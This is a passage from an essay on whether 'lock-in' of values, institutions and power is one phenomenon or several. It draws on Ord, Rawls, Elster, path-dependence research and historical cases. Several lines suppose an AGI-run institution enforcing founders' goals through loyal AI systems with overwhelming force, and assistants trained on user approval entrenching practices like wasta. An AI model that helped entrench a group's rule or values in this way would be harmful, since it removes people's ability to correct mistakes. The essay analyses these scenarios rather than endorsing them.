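The EA Forum's reference entry *Dystopia* gives examples of Ord's three kinds of dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The entry suggests North Korea as a local example. The society with the listening police is also an enforced dystopia if its laws are bad enough.

In a desired dystopia, most people want the system even though it has little value. The entry's example is Bostrom's world of busy machines with no consciousness, whose inhabitants might insist that their lives are worth living. The designed society would be a desired dystopia if its engineers had chosen badly, and the reflective society would be one if its debates had ended in a serious mistake. Ord's categories can't distinguish these two societies because they depend on who wants the outcome, not on how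 people came to want it.

Whether an outcome is a dystopia also depends on one's moral theory. The entry describes a future in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call that a dystopia because the same resources could produce far more happiness.

Ord's remaining type, the undesired dystopia, is one that nobody wants. The entry takes an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a society requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Each person takes the shocks for fear of being killed by the others, who would kill a rule-breaker for fear of being killed themselves. Everyone could explain what is wrong with the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.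 The institution is locked in although no one values it, so better arguments would not end it, but a way for everyone to stop together would.

### Equal odds, different causes

All three bans on inheritance can count as lock-in if the term means that far fewer outcomes remain likely. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from a view that people have reflected on and are still open to changing.

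The invented figures in the table cover the next ten thousand years and show what the definition leaves out. In this example, each ban would end only if someone produced a good argument for inheritance, meaning one that an informed and impartial outsider would accept.

| Society | Chance that a good argument appears | Chance that the ban then ends | Overall chance that the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
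| Reflective | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Enforced | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Designed | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

Each ban has a 99.91% chance of lasting, but for different reasons. The reflective society's ban is safe because there is probably no good argument against it. The other two bans would very likely survive a good argument, since many people in the enforced society might accept the argument but be too frightened to say so, and people in the designed society would hear it without being persuaded.

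### If a good objection appeared

The obvious way to tell the societies apart is therefore to ask what effect a good objection would have, but this is hard to check. The reflective society may go thousands of years without hearing a good argument for inheritance, so its 90% remains a guess. If it had dropped nine out of ten other practices that someone had shown to be harmful, that would be some evidence of openness. In each generation, it could also ask its best advocates to defend inheritance and see whether they persuaded anyone.

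Someone also has to decide which objections are good. Judges in both the designed society and the reflective one would honestly report that no good objection had ever appeared. An outsider who wanted to know which judges to believe would have to think about inheritance for himself.

A society can also be too open. If it gave up its values whenever a skilled speaker attacked them, it would be responding to the speaker's skill rather than to reasons. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that techniques such as lying and brainwashing should be discouraged during a long reflection and be especially off limits to people in power.

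### Rawls on two kinds of stability

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for a peace that people who disagree keep only as long as the balance of power makes it in their interest. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could dominate.

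Rawls contrasted this with an agreement that people support on moral grounds and would keep supporting if their side became stronger. He later said such an agreement has "stability for the right reasons". Historians can sometimes tell the two apart when the balance of power shifts. If a church gains a large majority and still protects the minority, its earlier tolerance was probably sincere.

The enforced society would fail the test, since its ban depends on the police staying stronger than everyone else. The society of electric shocks would fail even more clearly, because the shocks serve nobody, whereas a modus vivendi at least serves the interests of those who keep it. But the designed society would pass if the test covered only shifts of power, because whoever gained power there would support the ban. Excluding it requires the other part of Rawls's idea, that citizens should give their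 support through their own reason and a sense of justice developed while living under free institutions.

Rawls also gives a reason to be suspicious of the reflective society. He thought free discussion leads reasonable people to different religions and moral philosophies, and that only oppression could keep a whole society committed to one of them. On this view, ten thousand years of agreement about how to live would suggest that somebody had been silencing people. Agreement on a few principles of justice would be less suspicious, because people could reach them from different starting points. In interviews, MacAskill similarly suggests a compromise if some disagreements prove impossible to resolve, in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss.

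### Whether dissenters can speak and leave

Freedom to speak and to leave, which Hirschman called voice and exit, is easier to observe than openness to reasons. The enforced society allows neither and imprisons its critics. The designed society has no rebels to fear, so its constitution could protect both freedoms, though nobody would use them.

The absence of critics would suggest that agreement is enforced. Children in an ordinary society often disagree with their parents, so a free country of a hundred million people should contain some who want to leave their house to a daughter. If it contains none, something has probably prevented people from thinking of it. However, a designer who knew about this test could add a few harmless dissenters.

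The reflective society doesn't pass easily either. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience and to people alive now. A society that has debated a question for centuries may well lose patience with people who still reject the answer, and then only a firm right of conscience would protect them. Leaving is harder still. In his book, MacAskill favours fairly free migration between countries during the reflection, because where people move is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. But he also proposes norms or laws to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others, which might close the most attractive country to newcomers. The delay in settling space would also rule out the most complete form of exit.

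### How people came to approve

The remaining proposal is to examine how people acquired their preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. He called preferences that shrink in this way to fit what is available "adaptive preferences". The change is unintended, unlike the deliberate effort to want less that a Buddhist might make.

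Elster also suggested a way to recognise a preference that has merely adapted to the available options. It tends to change back when the options change, while a preference based on experience of both alternatives tends to stay. If the police disbanded and inheritance became legal, people who had told themselves they never wanted to leave anything to their children would soon start writing wills. This would show that their approval of the ban had depended on having no choice.

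Nobody in the designed society would write a will. Engineers gave people this preference from the start, so it isn't an adaptation to a restriction and would survive any widening of their options. Elster's sign of adaptation can therefore be used to identify people who have resigned themselves to a restriction, but not people whose preferences were designed.

Another possible test is whether people would endorse the process if they understood it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. The designed citizens might read the engineers' notes and be grateful, but the engineers produced that gratitude as much as they produced the dislike of inheritance, so it isn't evidence that the engineers were right.

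Williams's principle is hard to apply to ordinary upbringing, since every government teaches children to respect its laws. The most useful distinction is between shaping people's ability to judge and fixing their judgements. A school that teaches children to weigh evidence influences what they will believe, but it also gives them the means to reject what it taught. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares moral progress to science, which the physicist Max Planck thought advances when older generations die and others replace them. If moral progress also needs new minds that nobody has steered too firmly, parents who design their children could stop it, even in a democracy, merely by passing on the respectable opinions of their time.

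MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A believer might choose to be unshakeably certain that his religion is true, or a party member might choose a loyalty that nothing could weaken. Some people might choose to want to obey a particular teacher and also to want to keep that wish, which would make it harder to undo. No ruler forced the believer, and he fully endorses the process, but no later evidence can change his mind. Any test of agreement therefore has to cover both how people came to approve and whether they can still change their minds.

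### Reflection from different starting points

Even careful and honest reflection may not lead everyone to the same values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He finds it indeterminate, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they may give different answers. A woman who spent a century reading history and then a century raising children might end up with different values than if she had done these in the opposite order. He also finds the view circular, because she has to use her current values to decide which later self is ideal, though she was hoping the ideal self would tell her what to value. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become, and that they have to create themselves, often in the here and now.

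*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series written partly with Moorhouse, also doubts that people's values will converge. It argues that a truly great future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to home in on by default. If there are no objective moral truths, people who begin with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same views. Even if there are such truths, people might recognise them but not care enough to act on them. The series suggests that bargains between groups with different aims might partly make up for the lack of convergence.

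In the earlier interviews MacAskill was more hopeful. If there is a correct moral view, he would expect very well-informed people with a vast amount of time to converge on it, and if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists. But agreement is good evidence for a view only if people reach it independently. If everyone took advice from the same AI system, they might agree because of how that system was trained.

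Whether reflection converges also affects whether its result is lock-in. If reflection would lead to the same values from any starting point, reaching them would be neither path dependent nor a narrowing of uncertainty. The important event would be humanity's decision to reflect at all, since it could have ended up under a dictator instead. If reflection could have led to different values, settling on one set rules out the others. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that all "philosophically ambitious" institutions would eventually behave in very similar ways. If so, they say, their claim that many different value systems could be made stable would be true only of institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

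### Protecting the rules of reflection

A period of reflection that anyone could end by force would not last long, so somebody must stop wars, enforce the ban on brainwashing and prevent any group from leaving early to claim the nearest stars. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what they want could make the conditions for deliberation stable, so that only the results of the deliberation could change them. Keeping values open in this way means locking in some institutions, and probably the power to enforce them.

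Hanson objects to how much control this would take. He notes that within a few decades, many small local choices add up to broad changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it should be called "world government". People would also get used to a static life of discussion and come to see it as proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever by vetoing every proposal to stop.

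A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post that reprints these passages, replies that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they remain reversible in principle. Another answers that almost everything except extinction can be reversed with enough effort, so this rule would forbid very little. Allowing such changes would make the world less frozen than Hanson pictures, but it would remove much of the protection that the reflection was meant to provide.

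The danger of a permanent veto is easier to reduce. If ending the reflection takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of voters can prolong it indefinitely. To prevent this, the reflection could expire every fifty years unless two-thirds vote to renew it, which would let the same minority end it. MacAskill similarly suggests starting with a one-month pause and extending it only if people see a need. But a reflection that is easy to end may stop too early, when the most powerful group is tired of waiting.

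Another danger is that people could reflect badly for a very long time. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are, so fixing such flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* adds that each step of reasoning may contain an error, so long chains of argument need testing against experience. He would rather reflect while expanding into space than delay the expansion. Expanding would provide more evidence, but would also spread any mistakes people had not yet noticed.

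### Whether reflective agreement is lock-in

There is a strong case that the reflective society's values are not locked in. Mathematicians have agreed for over two thousand years that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and they will almost certainly still agree in another two thousand. Nobody calls this belief locked in, because anyone is free to check the proof and a flaw in it would change people's minds. Lock-in worries people because it could leave a society unable to correct its mistakes, and the reflective society can still correct its own. If its agreement counted as lock-in, people who wanted to avoid lock-in would also have a reason to stir up doubt about well-supported moral views.

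One reason to count reflective agreement as lock-in is that the reflective society may be wrong. If inheritance is harmless and the society's methods can't discover this, the ban will last as long as it would if police enforced it, and everyone else's sincerity won't help the people who lose by it. Openness is also harder to confirm in moral questions than in mathematics, because moral questions lack agreed methods of proof. If a definition exempted sincere reflection, every regime with fixed values would claim the exemption, and outsiders would have to settle the moral question before they could say whether anything was locked in. MacAskill's usage allows for locking in good habits of thought. In a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, he writes that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push towards values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

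The argument for counting reflective agreement as lock-in is stronger if the term means only that a feature is very unlikely to change over a long, stated period. Reflective agreement can meet that definition, and forecasters need a term that doesn't depend on whether the values are right. The prime number example shows that this kind of lock-in need not be bad, but it doesn't show that the belief is likely to change.

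However, reflective agreement is neither soft nor hard lock-in. Both terms describe an obstacle to change that is either too burdensome to remove or impossible for anyone to remove. The reflective society could legalise inheritance next week with little difficulty, and it keeps the ban because nobody has given it a good reason to lift it. A hereditary king who could abolish the monarchy with a signature but never does may look similar, but he differs if he would ignore a good reason to abolish it.

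Reflection could also turn into lock-in gradually. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, over hundreds of years, a group might grow increasingly confident about its values, making a large change steadily less likely. This growing confidence is harmless while people still respond to objections, but becomes dangerous if they start to treat it as a reason not to listen. The overall chance of change might be the same in both cases.

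## What the cases share, and whether lock-in is one phenomenon or several

The QWERTY keyboard and the reflective society's ban on inheritance might each last another thousand years. But a good argument could end the ban within a week, while typists have kept using QWERTY despite about ninety years of arguments against it. If "lock-in" covers both cases, it may refer to more than one phenomenon. The table compares these two with the other seven cases.

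| Case | What stayed fixed | What kept changing | What held it in place | Scope | Who could have reversed it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | The order of the keys | Machines, makers and typists | Typists' training, and too small a gain from switching | Most English-language keyboards | Schools, governments or large firms | About 150 years so far |
| Confucian learning in China | The standing of the classics | Dynasties, and the doctrines taught from the classics | Examinations, official posts and family ambition | Local | The emperor | About 2,000 years, with gaps |
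| American South | Landowners' control of cheap labour | Labour laws, voting rights and many of the families | Elite spending, violence and white supremacy | Local | Congress | From 1877 to about 1965 |
| US Senate rule | Equal votes for the states | Populations, the number of states and who chose senators | The amendment rule, and small states' interest in keeping it | Local | Three-quarters of the states, or a revolution | About 237 years so far |
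| Tokugawa Japan | The shoguns' rule and their limits on foreign contact | Trade, the economy and the reasons for the limits | Hostages, costly attendance and the absence of foreign enemies | Local | Strong lords, or a foreign navy | 265 years |
| Malthusian economies | Ordinary incomes, within a range | Technology, population and governments | Births that rose with income, and limited land | Most of the world, place by place | Families, if enough of them had had fewer children | Thousands of years |
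| Chatbots | Perhaps their users' beliefs | Models, users and tasks | Feedback between users and models | Users of one service, or of many | The companies, and users who leave | One year of data, but permanent in theory |
| Institution run by AGI | Any goal the founders choose | Anything the goal leaves open | Loyal AI systems with overwhelming force | Global | The founders, beforehand | Millions of years or more, in theory |
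| Agreement by reflection | A considered moral view | The people who hold it, and their arguments | The lack of a good objection | Local or global | Anyone with a good objection | Ten thousand years in the example |

In every case, something important changed while the feature lasted, and the change often helped the feature last. Planters kept cheap labour partly by replacing work gangs with sharecropping. Scholars probably helped Confucian learning last by rebuilding its theory to answer Buddhism. So even extensive visible change is poor evidence that nothing is locked in.

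Somebody could usually have reversed the feature, too. Emperors could have closed the examinations centuries before they did, and Congress could have enforced the Constitution decades before it did. Most of the historical cases were permanent in practice for a time because the people with the means to change them didn't want to. They were hard lock-in only for the people subject to them, who lacked those means. The institution run by AGI, which has never existed, is the only case in which perhaps nobody could make the change.

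The nine cases are not a fair sample, because each was chosen to separate two things that people confuse. So although Confucian learning lasted much longer than the shoguns or the southern planters, the last column does not show that values outlast power. Some cases are also described more broadly than others, which affects how long they appear to last. Emperors ruled in China from 221 BC to 1912, so "rule by an emperor" lasted at least as long there as official Confucianism, but no single family held power for nearly that long.

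### How one kind of lock-in produces another

People who hold power can use it to write rules, as southern elites did when they rewrote their states' constitutions from 1890, or to change values directly. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against them in 1209 killed about 200,000 people, by MacAskill's figure, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The Qin had also tried to destroy a rival school of thought, but their dynasty fell after about 15 years. Rulers trying to eliminate a belief by force probably have to keep up the pressure for longer than most regimes last.

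Rules can shape values more gently. *Culture and Institutions* (Alesina and Giuliano 2015) reviews research on whether culture and institutions affect each other. The version circulated in 2013 begins with Italy, which set up regional governments of the same design throughout the country in the early 1970s. The political scientist Robert Putnam and his colleagues found that these governments worked very differently, above all between the centre-north and the south, and attributed this to differences in trust and cooperation that went back to the self-governing cities of the Middle Ages. Later research found that Italian cities that were once self-governing still have more civic spirit.

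If Putnam was right, an institution created a value that outlived it and affected a new institution about eight centuries later. However, cities did not become free at random. Strong Norman kings held the south, and some northern cities were easier to defend than others. Whatever helped a city free itself may also have helped its people cooperate.

Better evidence comes from Buenos Aires, where it was more or less chance which squatters received legal title to their land. According to the studies that Alesina and Giuliano review, receiving a title changed people's views on individualism, merit and trust. Germany provides a similar test on a larger scale, because its two halves had been alike before the division and neither chose the border. After reunification, East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did. But the gap was closing fast enough to disappear within about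 two generations, and other researchers found that communism had changed attitudes in eastern Europe very little. Rules can evidently change people's values, but in East Germany the change seems to be fading now that the rules are gone.

Values in turn help rulers to keep power, because people are easier to govern when they think their rulers have a right to rule. In their model of the South, Acemoglu and Robinson treated power mostly as something an elite buys. Their later *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria* (2025) emphasises that political arrangements also need a justification. The Stuart kings of England, for example, claimed a divine right to rule. Their opponents used the same Bible and the same English traditions to argue that a king rules only by the people's consent. Part of the population quickly adopted this view during the political upheavals of the seventeenth century,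 and it helped to bring down James II in 1688.

Each kind of lock-in can produce the others, but can also undermine them. The Stuarts, for example, could not rely on the Bible to support them, because the people who disputed their power were reading it too.

### Whether freezing one holds the others

Some researchers think values and institutions form a joint equilibrium, in which each keeps the other stable. Alesina and Giuliano describe a model of trust and regulation by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. When people distrust one another, they want the government to regulate business even if officials are corrupt, because they expect unregulated firms to cheat them. When people trust one another, they want less regulation and put more effort into raising trustworthy children. A country could therefore settle into either high trust with light regulation or low trust with heavy regulation.

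Family life may work similarly. People who want to stay near their parents can't easily move for a job, so local employers have power over them, and they vote for minimum wages and limits on dismissal. In the model, those laws raise unemployment, which makes a close family more valuable as insurance. A reformer who changes only the labour law will meet opposition from people whose way of life fits the existing law.

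There is some evidence that changing one half creates pressure to change it back. When formerly communist countries with little civic trust freed business from state control in the 1990s, trust fell further and more people wanted the state to take control again. But the end of communism changed much else at the same time, so freeing business may not have been the cause.

A value could still lapse even if the institution supporting it were permanent. Suppose a value has a 1% chance of lapsing each year while its supporting institution stands, and a 5% chance each year after the institution ends. The institution has a 1% chance of ending each year while the value lasts. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens if someone makes the institution permanent.

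| | Chance that people hold the value after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| The institution can end too | 18% | 1 in 400 million |
| The institution is permanent, but a lapsed value never returns | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| The institution is permanent, and each year it has a 4% chance of reviving a lapsed value | 80% | 80% |

Freezing the institution doubles the value's chance of lasting a century, but the value will still almost certainly disappear within a thousand years unless something brings it back. In the last row, the value lapses for about 25 years at a time and then returns, because the institution keeps teaching it as well as protecting it. In the row above, the institution only protects it. An examination system teaches a value, but a clause about the number of senators probably doesn't.

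Acemoglu and Robinson give another reason why locking in one part may not lock in the rest. They treat a culture as a stock of ideas that people can connect in different ways. In one of their examples, the ideas are hierarchy, obedience and virtue. If people connect all three, a good person obeys those in charge. If they drop the connection between hierarchy and virtue, they still owe obedience to what is virtuous, but not to a ruler who isn't. All three ideas survive, but they now support a very different kind of government.

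They think something like this happened in Taiwan, which is a democracy where the Confucian idea of "the Way" of virtuous conduct is still central, while in mainland China the same idea has coexisted with autocracy. Someone who measured only whether people still honoured the Way would have found perfect persistence in both places and missed the difference in government, which mattered most to the people living there.

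Acemoglu and Robinson call ideas "entangled" if people can't connect one of them to something new without moving the others too. They argue that caste defined ritual purity, religious duty and occupation in traditional Indian culture, so nobody could reform one alone. English Catholicism was less entangled with the rest of life, so the state could ban it in the sixteenth century and readmit Catholics to public office in 1829 without rebuilding everything else. On this account, freezing one part of a society keeps the others in place only to the extent that they are entangled with it.

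The idea is useful but hard to apply in advance. Now that Taiwan has elections, it is easy to call Confucian ideas flexible, but an observer in 1950 might well have called them entangled with monarchy. Acemoglu and Robinson also take the stock of ideas as given, so their framework can't explain how long that stock will last.

### Reasons to treat lock-in as one phenomenon

The conversions from one kind of lock-in to another are one reason to study values, institutions and power together. Studying institutions alone would not explain why Italy's identical regional governments worked so differently. Anyone trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship would have to watch all three, since an ambitious group could start with whichever was easiest to secure.

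A shared cause would be a stronger reason to treat lock-in as one phenomenon, and social scientists have often assumed that there is one. North thought that everything that made technologies self-reinforcing in Arthur's account also applied to institutions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, brought the same model into political science. According to Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, he thought it should be even more relevant there than in economics. If North and Pierson are right, technologies and institutions become locked in through the same process and differ mainly in what people have invested in them.

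Lock-in might also be one phenomenon because all the cases seem to narrow the range of possible futures, though at least two of them may not. Malthusian incomes may never have had a likely alternative, and a moral view that people reach from every starting point would not have one either.

Hazard rates apply to all nine cases. We can ask how likely a keyboard layout, a creed or a dynasty is to end next year and compare the answers, which can help a planner choose between a treaty and a moral campaign. But the fact that hazard rates apply to all the cases is very weak evidence that they are alike in any other way. Hazard rates also apply to light bulbs and cancer patients, though bulbs burn out and patients die for different reasons.

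### Reasons to treat it as several

The causes in the table of cases differ so much that a remedy for one would often be useless against another.

| What holds the feature in place | What could end it | What would probably achieve little |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of coordinating | A date on which everybody switches | Persuading people one at a time |
| Spending by an elite | Making power dearer to buy, or control less profitable | A legal right that nobody enforces |
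| Upbringing and schooling | Different schools, and several generations of patience | Replacing the ruler |
| Force | Stronger opponents, or soldiers who desert | A better argument |
| Considered agreement | A better argument | A date on which everybody switches |

In *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!* ("Not all path dependence is alike", 2005), Beyer argued that the mechanisms behind path dependence are vulnerable to change in different ways, so a writer who doesn't name the mechanism has said little more than that history matters. He also thought that the general term makes social scientists too conservative, because they come to see change as a rare accident although the mechanism may give reformers an obvious way to bring it about.

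Even two old technologies can persist for different reasons. Beyer recounts an early study by David of mechanical reapers, which American farmers adopted long before English farmers did, although England had been ahead in the technology. Newly cleared American land was easy to plough in a way that suited the reapers. English fields had been in use for centuries and needed deep furrows, which obstructed the machines. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that the reaper's popularity had nothing to do with this difference. An English farmer would have had the same trouble whether all his neighbours owned reapers or none did.

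Railway companies with an unusual gauge and farmers with deeply furrowed fields were both constrained by decisions made long before. The railway companies of the American South solved their problem by agreeing on a date to change gauge. English farmers could not solve theirs by agreement, because the furrows would still have been there, but a better machine eventually helped them.

Dictatorships resemble the QWERTY keyboard even less. A dictator's position depends on punishing people who obey someone else, whereas QWERTY persists although nobody punishes people who use another layout. We could not learn from studying typists how many officers have to desert before a regime falls, or whether an automated army would desert at all.

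### Whether the category supports predictions

Philosophers of science have a test for this kind of dispute. Richard Boyd argued, from the late 1980s on, that useful scientific categories are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. A biologist who has studied a few robins can predict what other robins will eat and how they will nest, because common descent and interbreeding keep robins alike. Jade fails the test because jewellers use the name for two minerals with different chemistry, so an experiment on one may tell you nothing about the other.

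Edouard Machery used a similar argument in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) to recommend dropping a scientific term. Psychologists use "concept" for a summary of what dogs are typically like, for memories of particular dogs, and for a theory of why dogs behave as they do. Machery thought these had too little in common for discoveries about one to hold for the others. He concluded that psychologists would do better to study each under its own name.

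We can apply the test to lock-in using two predictions from the keyboard case. The first is that change is easier early on. This should also hold for a government that is still securing its position, and for an institution run by AGI, which its founders could decide not to build. It fails for Malthusian economies, since smaller families would have raised incomes in 1500 much as they would have in the year 1. The second prediction is that the feature will outlast the original reason for it, as QWERTY outlasted jamming typebars. The southern order did not clearly do so, since it weakened as machines replaced the workers whom landowners had wanted to control.

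The broad category is therefore a poor basis for prediction, although a better one than if its members had nothing in common. Narrower categories based on mechanism work much better, even when they group a technology with a law. Sweden's change of driving side is a good guide to what happens when railways change gauge, because the disadvantage of acting alone held both in place. Similarly, a landowning elite in Colombia may be a fair guide to one in Alabama.

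Sorting cases by mechanism is also difficult because real cases often have several. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a post on the philosophy of social science, lists things that can make an early choice hard to reverse: money already invested, knowledge useful only for the chosen option, and powerful people who would lose by a change. An electricity network might have all of these. Reformers who removed one would still face the others, and might wrongly conclude that they had chosen the wrong one to attack. So anyone who claims that something is locked in may have to name two or three mechanisms and say which matters most.

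A word that fails Boyd's test can still be useful for some purposes. "Chronic illness" covers asthma, diabetes and arthritis, which need different drugs. A doctor couldn't treat a patient on the basis of the phrase alone, but a hospital can use it to plan how many appointments it will need in ten years. "Lock-in" similarly describes how long people should expect to live with something, without specifying why it lasts.

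### Three ways to use the word

The term "lock-in" is short and roughly understood, but using it by itself for all the cases leads to what Rixen and Viola call concept stretching, in which people loosen a term to fit new cases until it no longer shows which cases are alike. They think this happened to "path dependence" once researchers used it outside the study of technology. North, for example, applied it to gradual change in institutions, although it originally described the same outcome repeating itself. Once a term covers that much, researchers find examples everywhere and stop looking for other explanations.

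Replacing "lock-in" with MacAskill's "persistent path-dependence" would leave out permanent outcomes that were bound to happen. His term is also no more specific about causes. A reformer who learns that a dynasty is a case of persistent path-dependence still doesn't know whether to try persuasion or force.

Claims of lock-in would be more informative if they stated the object, the mechanism, the scope and the time horizon. This is clumsy, and sometimes the mechanism is unknown, as it largely is for the respect for education that survived China's examinations, but it is useful to say so. Rixen and Viola use the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's ladder of abstraction, which places broad terms above narrower ones and lets people choose the level they need. "Lock-in" can remain as a broad term for asking whether something will last, but anyone who wants to predict or change it needs narrower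 terms.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems trained to match local preferences would strengthen the bad institutions that produced those preferences. This is more specific than the claim that "AI will lock in today's values", though people could easily summarise it that way. One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get things done in much of the Arab world. In the surveys they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job this way is common.

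One could restate the claim about Lebanon as a prediction that getting jobs through connections (the object) will still be normal in Lebanon (the scope) in 2050 (the horizon), because AI assistants trained on users' approval will help people use connections and make the practice seem respectable (the mechanism). This would be a soft lock-in of a local institution, since the companies could retrain their assistants. The evidence is incomplete, because people who say that a practice is common may hate it, and an assistant trained on their approval might help them get round it. Researchers could find out by comparing what different assistants advise and what job-seekers then do.

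Someone else might use the same sentence to mean that a world government will order loyal AGI to enforce the moral code of 2050 everywhere for a million years. That claim depends on whether AI systems can stay loyal and whether one government can dominate the rest, so no survey of Lebanese job-seekers could be evidence for or against it.
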